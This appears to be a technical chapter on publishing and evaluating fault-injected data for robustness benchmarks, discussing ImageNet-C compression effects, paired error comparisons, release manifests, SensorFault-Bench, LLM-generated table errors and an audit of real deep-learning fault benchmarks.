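Regenerating perturbed data from a seed can go wrong at many steps, and publishing the perturbed files avoids the problem. Anyone who downloads the noisy temperature series gets 20.25 °C as the ninth reading, whatever software they use. Readers also need the clean series. The last-value forecaster misses by 1.75 °C on the noisy series, but readers can learn little about its robustness from that error unless they know that it misses by 1 °C on the clean series.

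### Uses of the clean copy

The clean copy supplies the baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two classifiers on an ordinary test set and a harder one. The first classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the harder test set, but it loses 14 percentage points and the first loses only 5. Across 204 ImageNet models, the researchers found that many apparent gains in robustness came from higher accuracy on the ordinary test set. They therefore calculate

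effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the harder one. The function β gives the accuracy that a typical model with the same acc₁ would have on the harder test set. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a curve to 78 models trained without any method for improving robustness. If the curve gave 70% for the first classifier and 80% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −4 points. None of this is possible without the clean data.

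The clean copy also lets others inject new faults. A tester who wanted to study frozen readings but had only the noisy temperature series would be testing noise and freezing together.

Subtracting the clean copy from the perturbed one can reveal mistakes in the injection. For the rule "subtract three standard deviations from a random reading", the difference shows whether the publisher used the population or the sample formula. In the noise example, the differences are 0.3, −0.9, 0.45, 0, −0.6, 1.05, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.75 °C. Dividing them by 0.75 recovers the random values in the specification. On a longer series, a tester could also check that the noise averages zero and doesn't grow with the reading, which would have exposed the mismatch between YAMLE's documentation and its code.

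The differences between the two copies do not always reveal the mask. The fourth reading is 22 °C in both copies even though the fault affected it, because its random value was 0. A publisher should therefore release the mask as well.

### Paired comparison

If both copies use the same sample names, a tester can compare errors sample by sample. Let A and B be the errors of two models on the same sample, or of one model on its clean and perturbed versions. If A and B have variances σ_A² and σ_B² and correlation ρ, then

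Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

With equal variances σ², this becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). If A and B came from unrelated samples, the correlation would be zero and the variance 2σ². With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 0.2σ², or a tenth as much. A test on 1,000 shared samples then measures the difference as precisely as a test that gives each model its own 10,000 samples. The correlation is often high because some samples are hard for every model.

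SensorFault-Bench shows how large the benefit can be. Windmann and colleagues calculate clean and perturbed errors on the same 10,000 windows of data. On the wind turbine dataset, GRU's error under its worst fault is 0.368, with a 95% interval of 0.357 to 0.378, or about ±3%. The two lowest clean errors on this dataset also have intervals of about ±3%. Assuming GRU's clean error is equally uncertain, its degradation (the ratio of perturbed to clean error) of 1.064 would have an interval of about ±0.045 if the two errors came from unrelated windows. The actual interval is only ±0.008, presumably because windows that are hard to forecast raise both errors, so most of the variation cancels out in the ratio.

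Sharing the same data also makes comparisons between models more precise. Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 corrupted photographs. Both are right on 700 and both are wrong on 200. Only the first is right on 60 and only the second is right on 40, so the first leads by 20 photographs. The standard error of this lead is about 10 photographs, but it would be about 19 if each classifier had labelled a different 1,000. Calculating the smaller figure requires each classifier's result on each photograph, because the two totals (760 and 740) don't show how often the classifiers disagreed.

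Publishers should release each model's error on every sample, which takes very little space. For one SensorFault-Bench dataset, seven models tested on 10,000 windows under eight faults and no fault would need 630,000 numbers. Readers could then compare any two models window by window. On the Beijing data, the separate intervals for the clean errors of GRU (0.263 to 0.301) and ModernTCN (0.282 to 0.322) overlap, but this comparison may still show a clear difference between the models.

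If each laboratory draws its own faults, the laboratories' clean samples still match but their perturbed samples do not, which lowers the correlation and reduces the benefit.

### The compression of ImageNet-C

The file format of the perturbed copy can change the conclusion of a study. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared two versions of the Inception v3 image classifier, one trained normally and the other trained on images with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation varied from 0 to 0.4.

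They then tested both versions on ImageNet-C in two ways. In one test, they ran the published corruption code on clean images and passed the results directly to the classifier, without saving them to a file. This is called applying the corruption in memory. In the other, they used the corrupted images that Hendrycks and Dietterich had released as JPEG files. The table shows the accuracy on images with simulated fog, with changes calculated before rounding:

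| Fog level | In memory: normal training | In memory: noise training | Change | JPEG files: normal training | JPEG files: noise training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3% | 65.1% | −2.1 | 61.3% | 62.9% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 63.8% | 60.4% | −3.4 | 56.5% | 57.7% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 59.5% | 53.8% | −5.8 | 51.2% | 51.3% | +0.1 |
| 4 | 58.1% | 51.3% | −6.8 | 50.1% | 49.3% | −0.7 |
| 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | −11.4 | 42.9% | 40.3% | −2.5 |

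Noise training reduced accuracy at every level of fog on the images in memory, but appeared to improve it at levels 1 to 3 on the JPEG files. The gain at level 3 is about 50 images out of 50,000 and could easily be chance, but the gain at level 1 is nearly 800. Reduced contrast produced the same pattern, with losses at all five levels in memory and gains at the three mildest levels on the files.

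The difference was much larger for noise itself. Averaged over the five levels of Gaussian noise, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on images in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files. At level 5, the noise-trained classifier was right 57% of the time in memory and 10% of the time on the files. It recognised one noisy photograph of a space shuttle in memory with 99% confidence, but labelled the JPEG version a submarine.

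Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to JPEG compression, although people can barely see the difference between the images. JPEG discards fine detail, so it changes the noise that the classifier had learned to handle. Each released image therefore contains two faults, the named corruption and the compression.

Compression may also explain why noise training seemed to help with mild fog. When the researchers tested JPEG compression as a separate corruption, noise training raised accuracy from 56.2% to 63.6%. A similar benefit on the released files could have outweighed the harm noise training does in fog. Results on CIFAR-10-C fit this explanation. Its files are numerical arrays, which add no compression artefacts, and noise training reduced accuracy on them at every level of fog and contrast. However, the images and the network were also different.

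Testing on images corrupted in memory and testing on the saved JPEG files are both legitimate, since many cameras save photographs as JPEGs. But comparing one classifier's score in memory with another's score on the files would be a mistake. On Gaussian noise, it would make the noise-trained classifier appear to beat an identical copy of itself by 27 points. Anyone with the clean images can test whether compression explains the gap by applying the corruptions, saving the results as JPEGs and running the classifiers again.

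The study also shows why the perturbed copy is worth releasing despite such problems. Ford and colleagues couldn't apply motion blur, snow or frost in memory because they had trouble installing software that the corruption code needed, but they could still test all three on the released files.

They advised later researchers to keep the two kinds of result apart, but both methods are still in use. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, applied every corruption in memory and warned that this can affect results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. The simplest solution is to publish the perturbed files in a lossless format, which stores every value exactly.

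### Decisions behind the clean data

The clean data also depends on researchers' choices. Windmann and colleagues made two of their four datasets from larger archives. For the Beijing data, they screened every monitoring station by the same rules, splitting each record at long gaps. They then chose the station with the longest remaining stretch that was reasonably similar to the median of all stations. For the wind turbine data, they removed channels that might leak information about the target and averaged the 10-minute readings into hourly ones.

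The averaging affects how realistic an injected fault is. SensorFault-Bench's largest spike adds 7.5 standardised units to one hourly value. A single faulty 10-minute reading would have to be off by 45 units to produce the same spike, because the hourly average divides its error by six.

The researchers forward-filled the shorter gaps in the forecast targets as well as the inputs. Filled values make up 1.34% of the targets in the Beijing test windows and 0.22% in the wind turbine's. If the tenth temperature reading had been missing and the publisher had filled it with the ninth, 21 °C, the last-value forecaster would have a clean error of zero. Its degradation would then be undefined, because the formula divides by that error. At 1.34% the effect on an average score is probably small, but it favours models that repeat the last value. If the publisher marks the filled values, testers can leave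 them out.

Windmann and colleagues released both curated datasets as versioned records on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. They also published the preprocessing scripts, the code for the faults, the default seed and the exact software versions. Later testers can therefore start from the same clean values even if the original archives change. The benchmark's code draws the faults during each test, so the perturbed inputs can still depend on the tester's software and hardware.

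When the researchers redrew the windows and the faults, the models' rankings stayed similar, but in at least one redraw, three of the seven models had a different worst fault on the Beijing data. A second laboratory that drew different random values might therefore confirm which model is most robust but disagree about which fault harms another model most. Publishing the perturbed windows would remove this source of disagreement.

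### A release manifest

A manifest is a file that lists everything in a release. For a fault model, it should cover at least seven items:

| Item | What to include | Entry for the noisy temperature series |
|---|---|---|
| Clean files | The data before injection, with any filled gaps marked | 20, 21, 23, 22, 20, 19, 18, 19, 21 and 22 °C; no filled gaps |
| Perturbed files | The exact inputs for the models, in a lossless format | 20.3, 20.1, 23.45, 22, 19.4, 20.05, 17.85, 19.15 and 20.25 °C |
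| Masks | The affected entries and the random values | 1 for positions 1 to 9 and 0 for position 10; the nine values of Z |
| Parameters | The complete fault specification | Gaussian noise, s = 0.5, standard deviation 0.75 °C, no rounding |
| Code version | The injection script and the version of every library | The script's version number and a list of library versions |
| Checksums | One for each file | One each for the clean file, the perturbed file and the mask |
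| Licence | The terms for the data and the code | For example, CC BY 4.0 for the data and Apache 2.0 for the code |

The checksums help to find the cause of a disagreement. If two laboratories report different scores for the same model and their perturbed files have the same checksum, the cause must be in how they ran or scored the model. If the checksums do not match, the laboratories can subtract one file from the other to see which readings differ.

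The clean and perturbed files should share a version number. If a publisher corrects an error in the clean data but keeps the old perturbed files, the two sets will differ by the correction as well as the fault.

### Storage

Perturbed data can take up a lot of space. At 224 by 224 pixels and three bytes per pixel, ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images would need about 564 GB without compression. Lossless compression saves little space on noisy images because random noise has no pattern to exploit. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C contains about 6.4 bits of randomness in each 8-bit value, which limits the saving to about a fifth.

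A publisher could release a smaller set in full. With 5,000 photographs instead of 50,000, the images for all 75 corruptions would take up about 56 GB. The standard error of a classifier's accuracy on one corruption would be at most 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the full set. For the remaining images, the publisher could provide the code and a checksum for each file, so that testers who regenerated them could at least check that their copies matched the originals.

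Sensor data are usually smaller. Storing every perturbed window for SensorFault-Bench's four datasets and eight faults would take about 29 GB with 32-bit numbers, over 90% of it for the 862 road sensors in the Traffic dataset. Storing the fault draws instead would take much less space. For seven of the eight faults, the severity, the affected channels and the positions are enough to recreate the perturbed window from the clean one. Noise also needs a separate random number for each affected reading, which comes to less than 1 GB for Traffic.

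### Licences and privacy

A publisher may not have the right to redistribute the original data. TensorFlow Datasets, for example, makes users supply their own ImageNet files. In such cases the publisher can instead release the fault draw, along with checksums for the clean and perturbed files. Anyone who obtains the originals legally can then recreate the perturbed files and check them.

The fault draw should not reveal the protected data. Random noise that is independent of a photograph reveals nothing about it. But when a fault overwrites readings, the differences between the clean and perturbed values can reveal a lot about the clean data. If a thermometer freezes at 23 °C while the clean readings are 22, 20 and 19 °C, the differences of 1, 3 and 4 °C show exactly how the temperature fell. The publisher should release the start and length of the frozen stretch instead of the differences.

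A licence that allows redistribution may still set conditions. The curated SensorFault-Bench datasets have a CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, which requires people who share adapted versions to use the same terms. This requirement probably applies to perturbed copies too.

Privacy can be a good reason not to publish clean data, particularly medical records. But releasing only noisy copies may give little protection. If a publisher releases 100 independent draws of the temperature series with noise of 0.75 °C, anyone can average them and recover each reading to within about 0.08 °C. It is safer to keep both the clean and noisy copies under controlled access, or to run the public test on data that contain nothing private.

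### Training on a published fault set

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues found that scores may be inflated even when developers comply. In a small experiment, they trained classifiers on images altered by shifting, shearing or rotating, then tested them on motion blur. These classifiers did much better than one trained on clean images, even though none of their training images had motion blur, while training on altered colours did not help. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlapping shifted copies look much like a blur.

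To measure this similarity, the researchers used a separate classifier that turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. For an alteration t, let f(t) be the average change that it causes in the features. The distance between a set of training alterations and a test corruption c is

d = min ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

where a ranges over a large sample of the training alterations and E averages over random versions of the corruption. The minimum matters because a model can learn from a few similar examples even if most of its training images look nothing like the corruption. The researchers trained models on 512 combinations of alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between this distance and the model's error was above 0.6, so models generally did better on corruptions that resembled their training images.

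Mintun and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet. They wrote 30 new corruptions, chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a normally trained model would have about the same error on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at the results for the training methods under test.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement over normal training: ImageNet-C | Improvement over normal training: new corruptions |
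|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lost most of its advantage on the new corruptions. On ImageNet-C it was almost tied with AugMix, which combines several common image alterations, but AugMix was clearly better on the new ones. Five other robust models that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new corruptions weren't simply harder.

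The new test set also has limits, because a ranking based on ten corruptions can depend on one or two of them. Without two of its corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for normal training.

Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back a set of corruptions for the final test, just as researchers hold back test images. The corruptions used during development should also look different from those in the final test. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C resemble the other 15, so by this standard they are a poor choice for development.

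Some of SensorFault-Bench's training faults also closely resemble its test faults. Training on the benchmark's training faults reduced average worst-scenario degradation by 0.001 to 0.039 on the four datasets. The benefit persisted across three training seeds only on Traffic, where missing data was the worst fault for six of the seven models. The training fault PacketLoss also fills gaps by repeating the last value, so the similarity may explain some of the improvement.

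Even if the perturbed files were kept secret, a developer who knows the fault formula could produce unlimited training data from any clean dataset, so publishing them adds little risk. The main extra danger is that a model memorises the published files. A tester can check for this by applying newly drawn faults to the clean copy, because a model that has learned only the published files should do noticeably worse on the new ones.

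An organiser who wants a stronger safeguard can hold back a whole family of faults until developers have submitted their models. Publishing the checksums of the hidden files at the start would let anyone check later that the organiser had not changed the test after seeing the submissions.

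## Realism against control

Engineers who inject a fault know exactly what changed, but they may not know whether it can really happen, as they would with a fault found in a plant's records. Few datasets offer both kinds of knowledge, so testers usually have to give up some realism to get more control, or vice versa.

### What control buys

Suppose a thermometer logs 16.5 °C. Without a second thermometer, nobody can tell whether the sensor failed or somebody opened a window. If both happened, nobody can tell how much of the forecast error each caused. However, a tester who injected that reading as a fault would know that the true value was 21 °C. Windmann and colleagues inject one fault at a time, so the effects of different injected faults don't mix.

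Control also makes rare faults easier to study. A tester can inject 100 examples of a fault in minutes. If the fault occurs in each sensor once a year, collecting that many real examples takes 100 sensor-years, and they will differ in strength, duration and weather. The tester can also repeat the injected faults at ten strengths to find where a model starts to fail, test every model on the same faults, or study a fault that the plant has never had.

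### What control gives up

An injected fault reveals how much harm a fault does when it occurs, but a buyer also needs to know how often it occurs. Lowering the ninth temperature reading by 4.5 °C raises the last-value forecaster's error from 1 to 5.5 °C and the averaging forecaster's from 1.67 to 2.17 °C. If the fault affects a share p of such forecasts, their average errors are

last-value: 1 + 4.5p

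averaging: 1.67 + 0.5p

The last-value forecaster is better when p is below one in six and worse when p is above it, but fault injection cannot determine p.

Real faults also depend on operating conditions. Suppose a weak battery makes a thermometer fail mostly in the cold, when the temperature is harder to forecast. A failure adds 1 °C to the forecast error in mild weather and 3 °C in cold weather, and a fifth of all hours are cold. Failures injected at random hours add 1.4 °C on average, but if four-fifths of real failures happen in the cold, those add 2.6 °C on average. Testing with random failures would then understate the added error by almost half.

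The same battery might also cause both noise and gaps in the readings. Testing a model on each separately would not show how it handles both at once.

### Evidence from photographs

The dispute depends on whether models that withstand synthetic faults also withstand natural changes. Taori and colleagues tested this using effective robustness, a model's accuracy beyond what its clean accuracy would predict. Their main natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that three of them had earlier helped gather to reproduce ImageNet's test set. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had only a 0.24 correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

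Averaging results over many corruptions could have hidden a few useful ones. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on newly collected photographs better than others. But models trained on images with altered brightness or blur did not gain much effective robustness on those photographs.

ImageNetV2 also left little variation to predict, because clean accuracy accounted for nearly all the differences between ordinary models. Even the best of the more accurate models beat the expected accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Almost any predictor will correlate weakly with scores that vary this little.

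In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used a natural test much closer to a synthetic one. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and compared ten models' errors on them with the same models' errors on ImageNet-C's four simulated blurs. The table shows six of the models, all based on the ResNet-50 network. DeepAugment is a training method that distorts images by passing them through a second network with randomly altered internal values.

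| Training | Error on clean images | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Pretraining on ten times more images | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

The ten models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. The entry for one model, ResNet-152, is inconsistent, because its four blur errors average 72% but the stated mean is 58%. The four figures match its scores relative to AlexNet elsewhere in the paper, so they are probably in the wrong table and the mean may well be right.

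DeepAugment with AugMix gave the best result on real blur, with an error rate 7 points lower than normal training. Its error rate on clean images was slightly higher, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the gain, which is a real transfer from synthetic to natural faults. The gain on simulated blur was 20 points, so only about a third of it carried over. AugMix led pretraining by 5 points on simulated blur but by only 0.4 points, or four photographs, on real blur. Anyone who chose a model by its results on simulated blur would have made a good choice but overestimated its benefit on real blur.

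The two studies are compatible because the photographs changed in different ways. Real blur removes fine detail, much as simulated blur does. The photographs in ImageNetV2 have no particular defect, so there is little reason to expect training with noise or blur to help. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit in their own data. A shopfront classifier trained on North American photographs had an error rate of 27.2% on photographs from North America and 56.7% on those from France. The best of four training methods that use altered images reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%.

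The teams also agree about ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on it from 63.9% to 53.2%, and Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination. This is one of the clearest cases where training on synthetic changes helped with a natural one.

Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst frame in a short stretch of nearly identical video frames. On one video dataset, adversarially trained models beat the expected accuracy by 6.7 points on average, but they were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same kinds of model without that training. Their robustness to tiny synthetic changes carried over to tiny natural ones, but the training lowered accuracy so much that this robustness was useless in practice.

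### Later evidence from street scenes

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, to label every pixel of an image. They tested the models on Cityscapes images altered with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity level 3, then on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night.

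| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A corruption's name is a poor guide to what it can predict. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog much better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow worked best, even though it doesn't look like real snow. The weak result for night is less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes photographs lighter.

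Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation of 0.759 that "we do not need to go into the wild to capture images", which is too strong. Their correlations use raw scores, and a more accurate model tends to do better on both datasets, so part of the correlation could appear even if robustness did not transfer. The same effect should also have raised the fog correlation, so its value of 0.349 is even weaker evidence of transfer than it appears. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) makes the same comparison with ACDC and draws the same conclusion, so it adds little independent support.

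### Fitting and replaying recorded faults

A tester can keep the control that a fault formula gives while taking its parameters from records. Windmann and colleagues use standardised settings but leave the endpoints and distribution of severities adjustable so that an engineer can calibrate them to a particular system.

Suppose an engineer checks a thermometer against a reference after five faults and finds offsets of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 3.6 °C. In standardised units these are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.4. SensorFault-Bench's largest offset is 0.75, so it would not cover the largest of the five. MuViS-C spreads its offsets evenly up to 3, so about half of its test faults are larger than 1.5, although only one of the five recorded faults was that large. Drawing offsets from the five recorded values would match this thermometer better than either benchmark.

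Fitting a fault model requires recorded episodes with known true values, and there are usually too few. If the next fault comes from the same distribution as the first five, it has a one in six chance of being larger than all of them. The frequency of faults is also uncertain. After 300 days without a fault, the rate could still be as high as one in 100 days, at the 95% confidence level.

Records are also biased towards faults that are easy to notice, such as spikes. A small offset may go unnoticed for years, so magnitudes fitted to maintenance logs will probably be too large. The formula can also be wrong even when its parameters match the records. For example, a Gilbert model with the recorded loss rate and average burst length can still produce far too few long outages.

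In **trace replay**, the tester records which packets or readings a real system lost, then deletes the same positions from clean data, so no formula is needed. Packet-loss concealment challenges, in which competitors repair speech with gaps, apply loss patterns from real calls to clean recordings. The gaps therefore have realistic lengths and spacing, and the organisers can compare each repair with the original speech. If the trace covers several channels, replay also preserves which of them failed together.

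Replaying faults in recorded values is harder because the tester needs to know the errors. For example, if a faulty thermometer read 20.1, 19.4 and 18.8 °C while a reference thermometer read 21 °C each time, the error trace would be −0.9, −1.6 and −2.2 °C. The tester could add these errors to any other series, but could not compute them without the reference.

Replaying a fault trace on other data separates the fault from the conditions in which it occurred. For example, if a storm disrupted a radio link and the tester applies the resulting losses to readings from a calm day, the test no longer combines bad weather with missing data. Matching the trace to clean data from similar conditions would help, if such data exist.

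The supply of traces is also limited. A record of 1,000 readings contains 992 overlapping windows of nine, but if it has only four outages, the tester has only four examples of an outage. A trace stays the same whatever the system under test does, whereas in a live call, software may send less data after a loss and so change which packets the network drops next.

### Combined faults and simulators

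Injecting several faults at once can reveal damage that separate tests miss, and the true values are still known. For example, the last-value forecaster might run in a pipeline that fills any gap with the previous reading.

| Fault | Ninth input (°C) | Forecast error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 |
| Eighth reading 4.5 °C too low | 21 | 1 |
| Ninth reading missing | 19 | 3 |
| Both | 14.5 | 7.5 |

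The low eighth reading does no harm by itself, and the gap alone adds 2 °C to the error. Together they add 6.5 °C, because the pipeline copies the wrong reading into the gap. The order also matters, because the error would be only 3 °C if the pipeline filled the gap before the fault changed the eighth reading.

The number of tests grows quickly when faults are combined. Eight faults form 28 pairs, and testing each fault at five severities turns those pairs into 700 tests, not counting different orders or groups of three. Most of these combinations may never happen in the plant, so the tester needs records of which faults occur together to choose the important ones. Windmann and colleagues leave combined faults for later research.

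Unlike edited recordings, simulators can represent faults that change the world. Suppose the thermometer controls a heater. If it reads 4.5 °C too low, the heater switches on and the room gets warmer. The tenth reading would then no longer be 22 °C, so a test that kept the old target would give the wrong forecast error. A simulator of the room, heater and thermometer can calculate the new temperature, so the tester still knows the true value at every moment.

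A simulator describes only one system, and building it requires equations for the physical system, the sensor and the controller, with parameters checked against measurements. It is least reliable where its builders had no data, which often includes the extreme conditions that cause faults. Windmann and colleagues left system-specific simulators and faults that feed back into the process out of their scored tests.

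### Errors written by a language model

In tables, plausible mistakes are often hard to invent. A rule can easily damage a film title, but rarely in the way a person would. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* gives the example of BART, an older rule-based tool, which might change "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and "142 min" to "142 mix". The paper's system, TableEG, replaces the title with that of another real film and the running time with 521 minutes.

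TableEG is a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 12 real datasets, from ten fields, whose errors people had marked. Each training example contains an instruction, part of a table, and the expected output. For error generation, the output lists the cell, the type of error and the wrong value. The model is also trained to find and correct errors. Its training includes simple tasks such as swapping columns because language models tend to lose track of rows and columns.

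To use TableEG, the tester supplies a clean table, an error rate and the desired mix of missing values, outliers, broken rules and badly formatted entries. The model receives a sample of rows and returns a list of changes. The clean table and this list give the tester the same ground truth as any other injected fault would. As with paraphrases, though, the tester should publish the damaged table itself.

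*Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* reports that TableEG's errors resembled real ones more closely than those from BART or from GPT-3.5 without extra training. It also reports that error-detection algorithms performed about equally well on generated and real errors in nearly all the datasets. This second comparison is more useful than similarity alone because it tests whether generated errors lead to the same judgement of an algorithm as real ones.

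TableEG still depends on real, annotated errors, the scarce data it is meant to replace. Only one of the datasets holds sensor readings. It has 62,076 rows and eight columns, with an error rate of 0.01%. If that rate is a share of cells, the dataset contains only about 50 wrong values, too few for a model to learn much about how sensors fail. TableEG also works on small samples of rows, so it is unlikely to produce a slow drift over thousands of readings. Because the tester sets the error rate, the realism applies only to what the errors look like, not to how often they occur.

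### An audit of real-fault benchmarks

Using real faults does not guarantee a good benchmark. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, audited five collections of faults used to test tools that find and repair bugs. The faults are in the programs that build neural networks, such as an unsuitable loss function, and not in sensor data. Most came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

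According to the latest version of the audit, the collections contained 490 faults. The researchers excluded 185 for reasons such as dead links, duplicates and entries that were not bugs in a deep-learning program. They checked the remaining 305 against four conditions.

| Condition | Faults that met it |
|---|---|
| The faulty code matches the original source | 161 (52.8%) |
| The fix matches the original source | 222 (72.8%) |
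| The training data match the original source | 219 (71.8%) |
| The training data are realistic | 130 (42.6%) |
| All four | 47 (15.4%) |

One collection lowers the overall percentage considerably. It contributes 142 faults in which arrays have incompatible shapes, and only one of them met all four conditions. The contents of the training data hardly matter for such faults. Of the other 163 faults, 46 (28%) met the conditions, which is still low.

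Some of the failures show how easily a real fault can lose its realism. In one Stack Overflow question, a programmer listed a few correct values to illustrate a model's mistakes. The benchmark used this list, split into eight columns, as the training data. Other entries used fewer training rounds or less data than the original program, which added a second cause of poor performance to the fault under study. In another case, the benchmark copied the source faithfully, but the source used 10,000 rows of ones and 10,000 rows of zeros as its data.

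Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce the 90 faults that either met all four conditions or involved array shapes and met the two conditions on code. They ran each faulty and each fixed program 20 times. A fault in a model's performance counted only if the worst run of the fixed program was at least as good as the best run of the faulty one and a statistical test confirmed the improvement. They reproduced 49 faults (54%), and 46 of those gave stable results.

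Old software caused 19 of the 41 failures. Two of the collections didn't state which library versions they needed, and two others listed versions that the researchers could not install. In some of the remaining cases, the supposedly faulty program ran without an error, or the fix made no significant difference. A recorded fault therefore needs as complete a specification as an injected one.

The audit also contains evidence against relying on artificial faults. The tool DeepCrime, which injects bugs based on real ones, could have produced only 62 of the 305 faults (20%). Much of this shortfall arises because DeepCrime handles only one programming framework and has no array-shape faults. In the three collections where these limits mattered less, it could still have produced only 43% of the faults.

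### What SensorFault-Bench can say about a real plant

According to Windmann and colleagues, a high degradation in their benchmark shows that a model is sensitive to the injected fault, but a low degradation supports robustness only to the faults tested. A model with excellent scores could still fail if a technician swapped the cables of two sensors, because none of the eight scored faults simulates such a swap.

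The paper says that the benchmark's scores cannot certify a model as safe or determine its operating limits. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often faults occur, and it leaves out lasting faults in the target sensor, sudden changes in the process and faults that feed back through a controller. The paper recommends using it to screen models before testing them on faults recorded from the intended system.

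As one way to check whether the scores transfer, they suggest a field study that compares model rankings under simulated and recorded faults. They did not carry one out. A plant with a backup for each important sensor would be a good place for it, because the backup supplies the missing true values. The study could proceed as follows:

1. Record both sensors for long enough to collect many separate faults, and label the faults before testing any model.
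2. Use the earlier faults to calibrate the fault models, and keep the later ones for the test.
3. Train the forecasters and fix their settings without using any of the later faults.
4. For each later fault, run every forecaster on the backup's readings and on the faulty sensor's readings, and score both forecasts against the same true future values.
5. Inject simulated faults into the backup's readings from the same hours, once with the benchmark's standard settings and once with the calibrated ones.
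6. Rank the forecasters under recorded and simulated faults and compare the rankings.

Using the same hours keeps the weather and workload constant. Otherwise, a difference between the rankings could come from those conditions instead of the faults.

Kendall's rank correlation is a simple way to compare two rankings:

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

C is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Seven forecasters form 21 pairs. If three of those pairs are in opposite orders, τ = (18 − 3)/21 = 0.71. Unrelated rankings would put four or fewer pairs in opposite orders only 3.5% of the time, so even seven models could provide some evidence that the rankings are related.

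The study should compare rankings by degradation as well as by error. Rankings by error could agree because the more accurate models do better everywhere, a problem that also affects the correlations for street scenes. The study should also count each fault as one observation, however many readings it covers. A sensor stuck for a week gives 168 hourly readings but only one example of a stuck sensor. With 50 sensors that each fail twice a year, the plant would produce about 100 faults a year, which the researchers could resample to see how stable the rankings are.

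Testing both standard and calibrated settings would help explain a poor result. If only the calibrated faults reproduced the real ranking, the benchmark's formulas would be adequate for this plant, but its standard magnitudes would be wrong. If neither did, the likely causes would be faults that the benchmark lacks, faults that occur together or faults that depend on operating conditions. Replaying the recorded errors at other hours could then isolate the effect of the conditions, since the errors would stay the same.
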